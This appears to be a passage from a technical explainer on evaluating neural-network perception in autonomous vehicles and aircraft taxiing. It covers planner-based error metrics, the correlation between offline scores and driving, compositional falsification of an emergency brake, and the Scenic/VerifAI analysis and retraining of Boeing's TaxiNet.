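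In the real-car tests mentioned earlier, a person partly blocked the stop sign. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside its 19-metre stopping distance, and the average passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. At 10 mph, the average passed 0.75 at 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered at about 7 metres, just before the car reached its assumed stopping distance of 6 metres. PCD could miss a lapse like this because it is the greatest distance that meets the standard, regardless of what happens closer to the sign. Each speed was tested only once, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to speed.

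### Whether the picture or the network is at fault

Hoss and colleagues attribute perception errors to environmental influences, sensor hardware and perception software. Neither study compared cameras, so neither can isolate the effect of the hardware. But both gave several networks the same pictures, which partly separates the effect of the picture from that of the network. If one network finds the car and another misses it, the picture contained enough information and the error came from the second network.

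On the rainy night, GLIP detected the saloon reliably out to an average of 37 metres, and Deformable DETR out to 4. Over most of the range between those distances, the car was visible enough for GLIP to detect, so Deformable DETR's failures there came from the model or the way it assigns confidence. Beyond 37 metres, none of the five detectors was reliable on average, so the cause could be either the detectors or poor visibility.

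The altered sign in clear daylight is an easier case. Nothing blocked the camera's view, so the errors must have come from the networks. With the ambulance, part of the sign was missing from the picture. A better network might recognise the rest, but a better camera in the same place would not help.

It is unclear why none of the five networks detected the sign in the 25 mph run. The person may have hidden too much of it, or the networks may share a weakness, since they were all trained on the same image collection, MS COCO. The simulated runs probably understate how much the camera contributes to missed detections, because the simulator leaves out motion blur and simplifies the weather. The cause matters because engineers can retrain a weak network, but if the picture lacks the information, the car needs another sensor or must drive more slowly.

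### Comparing plans instead of boxes

None of these measurements includes the planner, the software that decides what the car does next. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed scoring a detector by its effect on a planner. Their planner is a neural network trained on 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories from Boston and Singapore. It takes a map and the boxes around nearby objects over the past two seconds. It divides the surroundings into 30-centimetre squares and gives the probability that the car will be in each one at a series of moments over roughly the next four seconds.

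The researchers run the planner twice on every scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's. They then compare the two sets of probabilities, *P* and *Q*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) × ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

Here *x* runs over the squares. The planning KL-divergence, or PKL, is the sum of the results over all moments. It is zero if the detector's errors don't change the plan.

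Suppose two hypothetical detectors are tested in a scene with four cars around a self-driving car. Each detects all four and also reports one car that isn't there, so both have 100 per cent recall and 80 per cent precision. Detector A's false detection is 15 metres ahead in the self-driving car's lane, while detector B's is 30 metres behind. To keep the calculation short, the planner in this example considers only one future moment and two options.

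| Objects given to the planner | Probability of driving on | Probability of braking | PKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True objects** | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| **Detector A's objects** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.76 |
| **Detector B's objects** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

For detector A, the calculation is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76. Detector A's false detection would make the car brake on a clear road, while detector B's would not affect how the car drives.

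Philion and colleagues found the same pattern with a real detector. Its worst scene by PKL contained a false detection directly in front of the car, which made the planner expect a stop. In another experiment, they removed five vehicles from each scene. The nuScenes detection score, a common benchmark metric that combines average precision with errors in position, size and orientation, barely changed with which five they removed, but PKL was higher when the missing vehicles were close or fast.

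The researchers also asked people online to judge which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, using 75 scenes on which PKL and the benchmark score disagreed. Of 730 answers, 79 per cent agreed with PKL. This suggests that PKL matches people's intuition better than the benchmark score does, but it is weak evidence about crashes. The researchers also doubted that all the participants had understood the task.

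Li and Yang (2023) point out in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* that a big change of plan is not always dangerous. A car may make a wide detour around a falsely detected traffic cone and lose only a little time, whereas a slight change of course may end in a collision. So their method measures how a perception error changes the expected utility of the planner's possible actions, where utility is a number for how good an action's outcome would be. It applies to planners that choose the action with the highest expected utility.

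In one of Li and Yang's examples, a car two metres wide can drive on or brake hard. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the car hits a cone and 0 otherwise, and braking always has a utility of −5. The cone is 2 to 3 metres to the left of the car's centre line, so driving on is better by 5. If the perception module places the cone 0 to 1 metre to the left, driving on appears worse by 5. The error has shifted the comparison by −10, and the car brakes unnecessarily. An estimate of 1 to 2 metres would also be wrong, but it would not change the comparison because the cone would still be clear of the car. Their score for an error is the largest such shift against the correct action across all alternatives.

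The choice of score can affect when engineers stop training. Li and Yang trained a lidar detector for 15 passes through its data. The nuScenes score tended to rise throughout, but neither PKL nor their own score improved much after the seventh pass. The comparison used recorded scenes, so it doesn't show which version of the detector would lead to the best driving.

### Scores compared with actual driving

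Answering that question requires letting the networks drive. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) made the best-known early attempt in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained a varied set of networks that turn a camera image into a steering angle without a separate perception module. For each network, they measured the average steering error on recorded driving. They then let it drive in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and measured how often it reached its destination, how much of the route it covered, and how far it went between infractions such as collisions.

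Recorded error correlated only weakly with driving quality. Two networks with the same error could drive very differently, and some with very low error drove catastrophically. Codevilla and colleagues suggest this is partly because random errors to the left and right may only make the car wobble, while a small but constant bias to one side eventually causes a crash.

Two changes improved the correlation. The first was to include pictures from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right, which probably helps because they resemble the camera's view after a network has strayed from the recorded path. The second was to change the error measure, for example by counting only whether the network steered left, right or straight on. The best measures had a correlation with driving over 60 per cent stronger than that of the mean squared error.

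Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison on harder routes. They used 36 routes in CARLA, averaging 1.5 kilometres, in weather the networks had not been trained on. Their main measure of driving was the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for infractions. The correlation was even weaker than in the 2018 study.

Aich and colleagues then gave more weight to errors on pictures where the network was uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network several times on each picture, with random parts of the network switched off, and calculated how much the outputs varied. The weighting improved the correlation by over 13 per cent compared with earlier measures, and by more in real-world tests with a radio-controlled car.

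Weighting errors by speed did not help in the 2018 study, even though stopping distance grows quickly with speed. This may be because the recorded driver kept to a constant 35 km/h except on bends, so speed varied little.

Both studies tested networks that steer or plan directly from sensor data, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors. Direct evidence is scarcer and somewhat more favourable. According to Aich and colleagues, Schreier and colleagues (2023) found that the nuScenes detection score correlated better with driving results in CARLA than other recorded-data measures did. A better detection score may therefore be a reasonable sign of better driving on average. But an average correlation does not rule out a detector like Deformable DETR, which led in clear daylight and failed on a rainy night.

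### Scores that depend on the planner

If a carmaker replaces its planner, every planner-based score can change even if the detector stays the same. Li and Yang show this with their own example of a car travelling at 14 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle that its detector misses. One planner brakes gently for comfort and needs about 30 metres to stop, and the other brakes harder and needs about 20. For the gentle planner, the worst place to miss the obstacle is 30 metres away. At 20 or 25 metres, the car would hit the obstacle even with perfect detection, so the miss makes less difference.

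Li and Yang reply that this dependence is not necessarily a drawback, but that it limits how engineers may use the scores. In their view, engineers should first verify the planner in simulation or on the road, then interpret the scores only for that planner and never compare scores from different planners. This is reasonable for a carmaker with one planner, because the danger of a missed obstacle depends on how hard the car can brake. It is less useful for a public ranking of detectors or for a supplier that sells one detector to several carmakers. Philion and colleagues' solution was a public server that scores every detector with the same planner, which makes the scores comparable but applicable only to a car with that planner.

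Verifying the planner matters because its faults can hide the detector's. If a planner ignores cyclists, missing one doesn't change the plan, so the detector's score doesn't drop. Even with a good planner, these scores are computed on recorded scenes and extend only three or four seconds ahead. They give more weight to errors that change the plan, but they don't cover the situations that the changed plan would create.

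## Finding the errors that matter in an emergency braking system

Simulating the whole vehicle covers situations that recorded scenes leave out, but nobody can simulate every combination of speed, distance and image. Dreossi and colleagues reduce the search by first working out where a perception error could matter, then looking for errors only there. They call the method compositional falsification because it analyses the perception module and the rest of the system separately, then combines the results.

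### Perfect and always-wrong perception

The first stage doesn't need images, because a simulator contains the obstacle's true position. The researchers can therefore replace the neural network with an imaginary one that is either always right or always wrong. In the emergency-brake model, only the car's initial speed and its initial distance from the obstacle then vary. The full procedure has five steps.

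1. **Simulate with perfect perception.** The researchers run the brake from many combinations of speed and distance and keep those in which the car never hits the obstacle. This safe set is U⁺.
2. **Simulate with always-wrong perception.** They repeat the runs with a network that reports "no car" whenever there is one. This safe set is U⁻.
3. **Subtract the safe sets.** The situations in U⁺ but not in U⁻ form the region of uncertainty. The car is safe there if perception is always right and unsafe if it is always wrong.
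4. **Search the classifier.** They generate pictures for situations in the region, run the real network on them and note its mistakes. This is cheap because nothing has to drive.
5. **Rerun the full system.** They put the real network back and simulate the situations in which it made mistakes. A run that ends in a collision is a counterexample.

If the errors are harmless, the researchers revise the region and search again until they find a collision or run out of computing time. The two imaginary networks sort the situations as follows.

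| Perfect perception | Always-wrong perception | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Collision | Searches for real errors here |
| Safe | Safe | Skips the situation |
| Collision | Collision | Reports a failure that better perception would not prevent |
| Collision | Safe | Does not expect this to happen |

The last row is an assumption. Seshia and colleagues, who restate the method, say only that one expects U⁺ to contain U⁻. The second row also relies on the assumption that a situation that is safe at both extremes is safe for everything in between.

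### Choosing 1,000 pictures

Step 4 needs a link between situations and pictures. The researchers made one by hand for the three picture factors described earlier (the other car's lateral position, its distance and the brightness). In all their examples, the distance in metres is 200 times the distance factor, so an obstacle 40 metres away has a distance factor of 0.2. The starting distance fixes this factor, and the search can vary the other two.

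The three factors form a cube with sides of length 1, and each point in the cube stands for one picture. Points chosen at random tend to clump together and leave gaps, and a gap may contain the failures. Mathematicians measure this unevenness by the discrepancy of a set of *m* points:

D = the largest value, over all boxes B, of | (number of points in B)/*m* − volume of B |

A box that fills a tenth of the cube should contain about a tenth of the points. The discrepancy is the largest deviation from this rule.

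A Halton sequence is one way to keep the discrepancy low. To get point number *i*, write *i* in base 2, reverse the digits and put them after the point. The number 6 is 110 in base 2, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8. The numbers 0 to 7 give

0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8

so each eighth of the line contains exactly one point. Eight random numbers would achieve this only about once in 400 attempts. For a cube, each of the three factors uses a different prime number as its base. An ordinary grid also covers the cube evenly, but the engineer has to choose its spacing in advance, whereas a Halton sequence can stop at any point.

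Dreossi and colleagues used a related method, a lattice sequence, to pick 1,000 pictures. They ran the image classifiers AlexNet and Inception-v3, both trained on the ImageNet photo collection, on these pictures. From each network's results they interpolated a map that predicts whether the network will detect the car at any point in the cube. When they checked each map on 300 random pictures, the AlexNet map mispredicted the network's result on about 26 and the Inception-v3 map on about 52. Maps with this many errors can help choose where to test but cannot replace the final simulation.

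The maps also show where each network failed. AlexNet usually detected a car in either lane but tended to miss one in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training data had too few pictures like that. Inception-v3 detected the car in more of the pictures. One of its failures was surrounded by correct answers, and a coarser set of samples could easily have missed it.

### Collisions and harmless errors

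The researchers then connected AlexNet to the emergency brake in the simulation program Simulink. The car started at 0 to 40 mph, between 0 and 60 metres from a stationary vehicle. The brake relies on the camera only beyond the radar's 30-metre range, so the search could ignore starting distances under 30 metres.

According to the map, AlexNet would miss a car near the middle of the road (lateral position 0.4 to 0.5) in a dark picture (brightness 0.2). The researchers tried such errors at several points in the region of uncertainty.

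| Initial speed | Initial distance | Robustness value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | Collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | Collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | Safe |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | Safe |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | Safe |

A labelled test set would count all six as the same error, a missed car, but only three led to a collision.

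To check whether the missed detections had caused the collisions, the researchers moved the other car sideways to a position where AlexNet detected it, keeping the speed, distance and brightness the same. Both collisions disappeared. The robustness value rose from −23.86 to 9.09 in the run from 27 mph and 45 metres, and from −24.38 to 12.41 in the run from 31 mph and 56 metres. This is strong evidence that the classifier's errors caused the collisions, at least in the simulation.

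The isolated Inception-v3 failure did not affect whether the simulated car crashed. Its distance factor of 0.0244 corresponds to 4.88 metres, well within the radar's range. From that distance, the car crashes at any initial speed between 4 and 40 mph, even if the network detects the obstacle. Correcting this error would improve the network's score without preventing any collisions in the model.

In the table, a car that starts at 25 mph crashes from 40 metres but not from 45, and a car at 24 mph does not crash from 35. If the network missed the obstacle until the car reached the radar's 30-metre range, and the speed stayed constant, both 25 mph runs would be in the same state at that point and end the same way. Something else must differ between them, such as the car's speed at 30 metres or the moment when the network first detects the obstacle. The paper does not explain the difference,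 and it specifies one picture for each run although the view changes as the car approaches. So the six runs show that identical errors can have different outcomes, but they don't show how to predict which errors are dangerous.

### A cow detector with 95 per cent accuracy

In a second case study, Dreossi and colleagues put the cow detector described earlier into Udacity's driving simulator. The car follows a fixed route and brakes to a stop when the network reports a cow. The researchers skipped the simulations with perfect and always-wrong perception and searched the network directly.

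The researchers varied the cow's orientation, its position (by up to 4 metres to either side) and the strength of red in the picture. They sampled these factors once with a Halton sequence and once with a grid. Both sets revealed a cluster of failures in the same corner of the cube formed by the three factors, and one also revealed an isolated failure elsewhere. When the researchers simulated driving with the misclassified images, most of the images led to a collision with the cow, though the researchers do not say how many they tried.

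The network's score of 95 per cent on held-out images did not show that its failures were clustered. The cow's orientation, colour and position across the road stay much the same as the car approaches, so a network that misses the cow in one image is likely to miss it in the next, as with the reflective paint in the earlier example. The model also has no radar to detect the cow at short range.

Seshia and colleagues later tried to reduce such failures by changing how the network learned. They used a penalty called the hinge loss:

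loss = max(0, *k* + confidence in the wrong label − confidence in the right label)

Training penalizes every wrong answer if *k* is 0, but if *k* is −0.1 it penalizes only those whose confidence exceeds that of the right answer by more than 0.1, so it concentrates on confident mistakes. When the researchers changed *k* from 0 to −0.1, accuracy on the counterexample images rose from 11 to 89 per cent, but on the original test set it fell from 69 to 50 per cent. A network that answers "cow" to nearly every picture could produce similar figures if most of the counterexamples were missed cows and about half of the test images contained a cow. Seshia and colleagues call the result preliminary.

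### Results that depend on the modelled car

The collision from 25 mph is surprising because the radar detects the obstacle at 30 metres even if the camera never does, and an ordinary car could stop in that distance. The table uses the earlier stopping-distance formula, with the same half-second delay and the same braking on dry and wet roads.

| Initial speed | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet |
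|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 14.5 m | 21.2 m |
| 27 mph | 16.4 m | 24.2 m |
| 31 mph | 20.6 m | 30.9 m |

On a dry road, such a car would avoid all three of the reported collisions using its radar alone. On a wet road, it would crash only from 31 mph, where it would need about one more metre to stop. With a half-second delay, it would crash from 25 mph only if it decelerated at less than 2.6 m/s² on average, compared with 7 m/s² for hard braking on a dry road. The simulated brake must therefore act later or more gently than such a car's would. One reason may be that the braking algorithm the paper cites as its source is for commercial vehicles.

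Better brakes would also shrink the region of uncertainty. With the dry-road figures, a car can stop within 30 metres from any speed up to about 39 mph, so camera errors would matter only between 39 and 40 mph. With the wet-road figures, they would matter between about 30 and 40 mph. Engineers who change the brakes, the tyres or the controller therefore have to recompute the region before using it to judge a network.

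The link between situations and pictures is another weak point. Every picture in the first case study shows the same desert highway with one car on it. If the program that inserts the car makes it look artificial, AlexNet may fail for a reason that does not exist on real roads. The search also cannot find failures caused by factors it leaves out, such as rain. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that a simulator or image renderer could supply the link automatically, but someone would still have to choose the factors.

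The search also relies on samples. Simulation tools estimate the safe sets from a finite number of runs, so the region's boundaries are approximate. The 1,000 pictures leave gaps between them. A box of failures that fills a ten-thousandth of the cube would contain 0.1 sample points on average, so the search would probably miss it. The pictures covered the whole cube, but starting distances of 30 to 60 metres correspond to distance factors between 0.15 and 0.30, so only about 150 of the pictures were at distances where the brake uses the camera.

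Dreossi and colleagues propose a way to turn the search into a proof. This would require a tool that can prove the two imaginary systems safe or unsafe, and a systematic way to cover the whole region of uncertainty. They leave both to future work.

### Whether "always wrong" is the worst case

The method skips every situation in which the car stays safe even when perception is always wrong. This is justified only if no other pattern of errors can do more harm.

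For missed detections, the assumption is often reasonable, because long gaps between detections can cause crashes and a detector that is always wrong produces the longest possible gap. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which tracking software keeps a stopped car on record until the detector has missed it 9 times in a row. After 5 more misses, a crash is unavoidable. If the detector missed the car in 8 of every 9 pictures, an error rate of 89 per cent, the software would never lose track of it, but only 14 errors in 1,000 pictures would cause a crash if they came one after another at the wrong moment. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a similar effect in simulations of a car following another vehicle, where the length of the gaps affected collisions much more than the overall frequency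 of detection. When the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate.

Occasional detections can be more dangerous than none if the controller starts a manoeuvre and then abandons it. For example, a car at 30 mph might steer around obstacles its camera detects and brake for obstacles its radar detects. With perfect perception, it changes lanes 50 metres before the obstacle and passes safely, while with always-wrong perception it stays in its lane, detects the obstacle by radar at 30 metres, and stops. But if the camera detects the obstacle at 50 metres and loses it at 35, the car moves partly into the next lane and then turns back. While the car is at an angle, the radar may point past the obstacle and detect it too late. Compositional falsification would skip this situation because it is in both U⁺ and U⁻, even though an intermittent error could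 cause a crash.

A yes-or-no classifier can give only one wrong answer for each picture, but a module that estimates distance can give infinitely many. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) points out that if the module reports an object as further away or faster than it is, the car may fail to brake, as it would after a missed detection. If the module reports the object as closer or slower, the car may brake unnecessarily. Which error is worse depends on the situation, as with false negatives and false positives.

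*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of errors by altering the information that passes from perception to control. It simulates a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, 8,695 times without added errors and 9,661 times with them. Missed vehicles, blind regions, phantom vehicles, delayed information and a drift in the angle of detected objects all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought vehicles closer together but did not significantly increase collisions. These results come from one type of intersection, so the ranking of errors could change elsewhere. The paper also distinguishes permanent faults, the only kind that always-wrong perception represents, from transient faults, which occur briefly, and intermittent faults, which come and go at irregular intervals.

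Engineers can avoid the assumption by leaving out step 2, the always-wrong simulation. Dreossi and colleagues note that the method still works if the whole of U⁺ becomes the region of uncertainty. The search then covers every situation that is safe with perfect perception, including the lane-change example, but has more situations to examine. It would also have to try sequences of errors that change over time, because a single picture cannot show an obstacle disappearing halfway through a manoeuvre.

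### Searching whole environments with less simulation

Later methods aim to find failures with fewer or shorter simulations. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main approaches. In Bayesian optimisation, a statistical model predicts the robustness value of untried situations, and the search picks the most promising one. Genetic algorithms combine and alter the situations that came closest to failure. Both usually simulate every new situation from the beginning.

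Elimelech and colleagues tested a car whose controller, a neural network, turns lidar images directly into steering and acceleration. They looked for positions for three obstacles on a winding track that would make the car crash. Their method, meta-planning, builds a tree of simulated scenes.

1. Place the obstacles at random and simulate the drive, recording the car's path and everything its sensor observes.
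2. Choose a scene from the tree. Most of the time this is the scene in which the car came closest to a collision, and otherwise it is one that leads the search into less explored arrangements.
3. Move one or more obstacles in that scene.
4. Find the first moment at which the car would have observed the change, and simulate the drive again only from there.
5. If the car crashes, stop. Otherwise, add the new scene to the tree and return to step 2.

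The fourth step saves time because the car behaves the same way until it can sense a difference. If a drive takes 100 control cycles and the car first senses the moved obstacle in cycle 70, the simulator can reuse the first 69.

The table shows the effort each method needed to find a crash on the longest of three tracks, averaged over 20 attempts per method. The fastest version of meta-planning compares scenes only by where their obstacles are, ignoring the paths the car took.

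| Method | Scenes tested | Control cycles simulated | Cycles compared with random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random placement** | 240 | 21,726 | 100% |
| **Genetic algorithm** | 211 | 19,357 | 89% |
| **Bayesian optimisation** | 156 | 14,411 | 66% |
| **Meta-planning, fastest version** | 110 | 7,518 | 34% |

Most of the saving came from testing fewer scenes. Each test also took about 68 cycles on average instead of 91, because the simulator could reuse part of earlier runs. The advantage was smaller on the shortest track, where meta-planning needed 58 per cent as many cycles as random placement, and the genetic algorithm was slower than random placement.

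The comparison used one controller and one simple simulator, with default settings for Bayesian optimisation. The researchers do not claim that meta-planning will always be faster, and say that different methods suit different problems. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, also from 2026, considers another kind of search tool.

Meta-planning removes some of the braking study's restrictions. It takes a description of the surroundings as input, and the simulator generates sensor data from that description as the car moves, so each error can affect what the car observes next. The number of obstacles can vary, and the requirement can include reaching a destination as well as avoiding collisions. The method also doesn't rely on always-wrong perception being the worst case.

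But it treats the controller as a black box, so engineers cannot tell from a crash whether the network misread the lidar image or steered badly after reading it correctly. Some crashes might even be unavoidable. Dreossi and colleagues can separate these causes because they also simulate the car with perfect perception. In a vehicle with a separate perception module, engineers could do the same for every crash that a faster search finds. If the car still crashes with perfect perception, retraining the module will not prevent the crash.

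## Searching weather, light and runway position for failures of an aircraft taxiing system

Rerunning failures with perfect perception also helped researchers diagnose TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran every test in a closed loop. They searched for light, weather and runway positions in which TaxiNet failed, worked out why, and retrained its network.

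### TaxiNet and its requirement

Boeing developed TaxiNet for a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. From each picture taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, a neural network estimates the cross-track error (how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing requires that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

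*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which uses the same taxiing problem as a test case, gives a steering rule for a related network:

steering angle = −0.74 × estimated offset − 0.44 × estimated heading error

Suppose the heading estimate is always right, but the offset estimate is always 2 metres too far to the right. An aircraft on the centreline will then steer left. It settles on a straight course only when the estimated offset is zero, which puts it 2 metres left of the centreline and violates Boeing's requirement. The same error in a single picture would hardly move the aircraft, because the network in that paper produces a new estimate every 0.05 seconds.

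Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without describing the training images, so they could not direct their search at known gaps. After they had drawn conclusions from a first round of experiments, Boeing told them how it had trained the network. They then trained their own copy and repeated the experiments, in case differences between the two sites' computers had affected the results. The published figures come from this copy, but both rounds led to the same conclusions.

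### A program that defines a distribution of situations

The researchers described the situations to test in Scenic, a programming language in which each program defines a probability distribution over scenes. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, explain why such a language is useful with the example of 12 cars on a road. If a computer places the cars completely at random, some will face sideways and others will overlap. A Scenic program contains the rules that make a scene realistic and leaves the rest to chance. For example, the line

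`Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))`

puts a car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the camera and up to 10 metres to either side, with every position in that rectangle equally likely. The line doesn't include a direction, so the car faces along the road by default. A program can also impose conditions on the whole scene. If a random scene breaks one of them, Scenic discards it and draws another.

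The program for TaxiNet covers six environment factors.

| Environment factor | Values |
|---|---|
| **Time of day** | 6 am to 6 pm |
| **Clouds** | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| **Rain** | None in two-thirds of runs, otherwise 25 to 100 per cent |
| **Starting distance along the runway** | 0 to 2,000 m |
| **Starting offset from the centreline** | Up to 8 m to either side |
| **Starting angle to the centreline** | Up to 30° to either side |

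Within each range, all values are equally likely, except that clouds and rain depend on each other. In a dry run, any of the six cloud types can occur, so each dry combination has a probability of 2/3 × 1/6 = 1/9. In a wet run, the program allows only clouds that can produce rain. The range for rain starts at 25 per cent because the simulator did not seem to draw rain below about that level. The researchers also varied tyre marks on the runway at first, but dropped them because the marks had almost no effect.

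They chose starting positions from which the aircraft could always reach the centreline within ten seconds, so an impossible start could not have caused a failure.

### How VerifAI runs and scores a test

VerifAI, the toolkit that found the collision with the orange car earlier, turns this program into tests.

1. **Sample.** VerifAI picks a value for each of the six factors.
2. **Set up the scene.** The flight simulator X-Plane puts the aircraft on the runway and sets the time and weather.
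3. **Simulate.** X-Plane draws the view from the wing, the network estimates the offset and heading error, the controller steers, and X-Plane moves the aircraft. This cycle repeats for 30 seconds.
4. **Score.** A monitoring program calculates the robustness value of the run.
5. **Record.** VerifAI stores the six values and the score in a table.

An aircraft that starts 8 metres from the centreline violates Boeing's requirement before it has moved. For these tests the researchers therefore used a weaker one, that the aircraft come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and then stay there. In temporal logic this is

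F[0,10] G (|offset| ≤ 1.5)

where F[0,10] means "at some moment in the first ten seconds" and G again means "at every moment from then on". A run satisfies the formula exactly when the aircraft is within 1.5 metres from the tenth second to the end. The robustness value is therefore 1.5 minus the largest offset in those last 20 seconds. An aircraft that strays by at most 0.9 metres scores 0.6, one that strays by 1.6 metres scores −0.1, and one that ends up 31.5 metres away scores −30.

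VerifAI can choose the next test without using earlier scores, through random sampling or Halton sequences, or it can use those scores through Bayesian optimisation or cross-entropy sampling. Cross-entropy sampling starts from a distribution such as the one in the table and repeatedly shifts probability towards the situations with the lowest scores. An ordinary Scenic program has a fixed distribution that cannot be shifted in this way, so Fremont and colleagues extended the language to let an outside search method choose some of the values. For example, an engineer could draw the colours of two cars at random but have Bayesian optimisation choose the distance between them.

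### Over 4,000 random runs

The first experiment used random sampling over more than 4,000 runs. TaxiNet met the weaker requirement in 55.2 per cent of them, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent. So in at least 35.7 per cent of runs, the aircraft stayed on the runway but either did not reach the centreline or did not stay on it.

With this many runs, chance could shift the success rate by only about two percentage points either way, so the choice of distribution matters more. Some runs failed because the aircraft started at an extreme angle or far from the centreline, and the program makes such starts as likely as any others. Failures might be rarer at an airport where aircraft nearly always start close to the line, and more common at one where they taxi mostly at dawn.

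The success rate is meaningful only because the researchers drew the runs at random. A search that moves towards failures would find more of them but would not show how common they are. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScenicProver* that falsification in general gives no guarantee about the probability of failure. Their tool, which builds on Scenic, combines random tests with mathematical proofs to provide such a guarantee.

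Vin and colleagues give the example of an emergency brake with three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if there is no rain or snow in the air. The camera, which uses a neural network, has no guarantee. The brake uses the median of the three distances. Suppose the vehicle ahead is 40 metres away and both guarantees limit the error to 1 metre. If the radar gives 40.8 metres, the laser 39.5 and the camera 12, the median is 39.5. Whenever both guarantees hold, the median stays within 1 metre of the truth, however wrong the camera is. Engineers can prove this instead of testing it, and use their simulations for narrow vehicles, rain and snow. With the same amount of computing, Vin and colleagues got a stronger guarantee this way than by testing the whole system at random. TaxiNet relies on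 a single camera, so its engineers could not use this shortcut.

### Early mornings, an intersection and clear afternoons

Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness value against each environment factor to find out when TaxiNet failed. There were only six factors, so they could spot the patterns by eye, though software can also learn such patterns as rules.

Almost every run in the late morning met the requirement, but in the early morning the aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline. The researchers attributed these failures to dim light.

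The starting distance made little difference except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the aircraft veered off the runway. The typical robustness value there was about −30, meaning the aircraft ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, and neither the centreline nor the edge markings are clearly visible in the simulated pictures of the intersection.

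The effect of clouds depended on the time of day. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much worse under the clear sky.

### An experiment with shadows switched off

TaxiNet's failures on clear afternoons were puzzling because the runway was easy to see. The network did very well at noon, the brightest time of day, which ruled out too much light as the cause. The researchers compared pictures from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the camera's view shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. The researchers hypothesized that the strong shadow led the network to misjudge the aircraft's position.

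The first 4,000 runs could not isolate the effect of the shadow, because the sun's height, the brightness and the shadow all change together between noon and 3 pm, and the aircraft's starting position also varied from run to run. So the researchers wrote a new Scenic program that kept the sky clear and the starting position fixed, and varied only the time of day. They chose the times with a Halton sequence and ran the tests once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off.

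The robustness value rose and fell sharply through the afternoon, but these fluctuations disappeared when shadows were turned off. The sun was in the same place in both sets of runs, so the difference must have come from the shadows. X-Plane's setting removes every shadow in the scene, so the conclusion that the aircraft's own shadow caused the fluctuations also relies on what the researchers saw in the images.

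This is stronger evidence than the study had for the other two causes, dim light and hidden markings. Both are plausible, but the study describes no equivalent test for them, such as brightening the morning pictures while leaving the sun low.

The result also shows that "the aircraft's shadow is in view" would be a better description of the failure condition than "2 pm with a clear sky". The shadow's position in the picture depends on the direction of the sun relative to the runway, so on a runway with a different heading it would enter the picture at another time. A rule against using TaxiNet to taxi on clear afternoons might therefore protect aircraft on this runway but not on another.

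### Replacing the network's estimates with true positions

A run can fail because the network estimates the position incorrectly or because the controller steers badly even with a correct estimate. To distinguish between these causes, Fremont and colleagues reran the counterexamples using the true offset and heading error from X-Plane instead of the network's estimates. They kept the starting positions, controller and simulated aircraft the same. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the researchers attributed all the failures to the network.

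This is the same perfect-perception simulation as in the emergency-brake study, but run on failures already found rather than beforehand to choose where to search. It shows that better estimates would have been enough to prevent the failures. A different controller might also have prevented some of them with the same network, for example by ignoring sudden jumps in the estimated position or holding its course for a few seconds when the markings disappeared.

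The substitution also does not show whether a better network could have made the correct estimate from the same picture. On a clear afternoon it probably could, because the markings are still visible beside the shadow. At the intersection, the picture may contain too little information about the aircraft's position.

### Retraining the network

The researchers first generated a completely new set of training images from the Scenic program in the table, taking one image from each random situation. They kept the set size and training settings the same as the original, so any change in performance had to come from the choice of images or from chance. They then trained a second network on situations from a Halton sequence, and a third on a set with more images from the difficult parts of the runway.

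| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing's original selection** | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| **Random situations** | 82% | 3.9% |
| **Halton sequence** | 83% | 0.6% |
| **More from the start of the runway and the intersection** | 86% | 0.5% |

Random situations alone removed most of the failures. Under every type of cloud, TaxiNet's performance no longer varied with the time of day, even though nobody had selected pictures with shadows or dim light for the new set.

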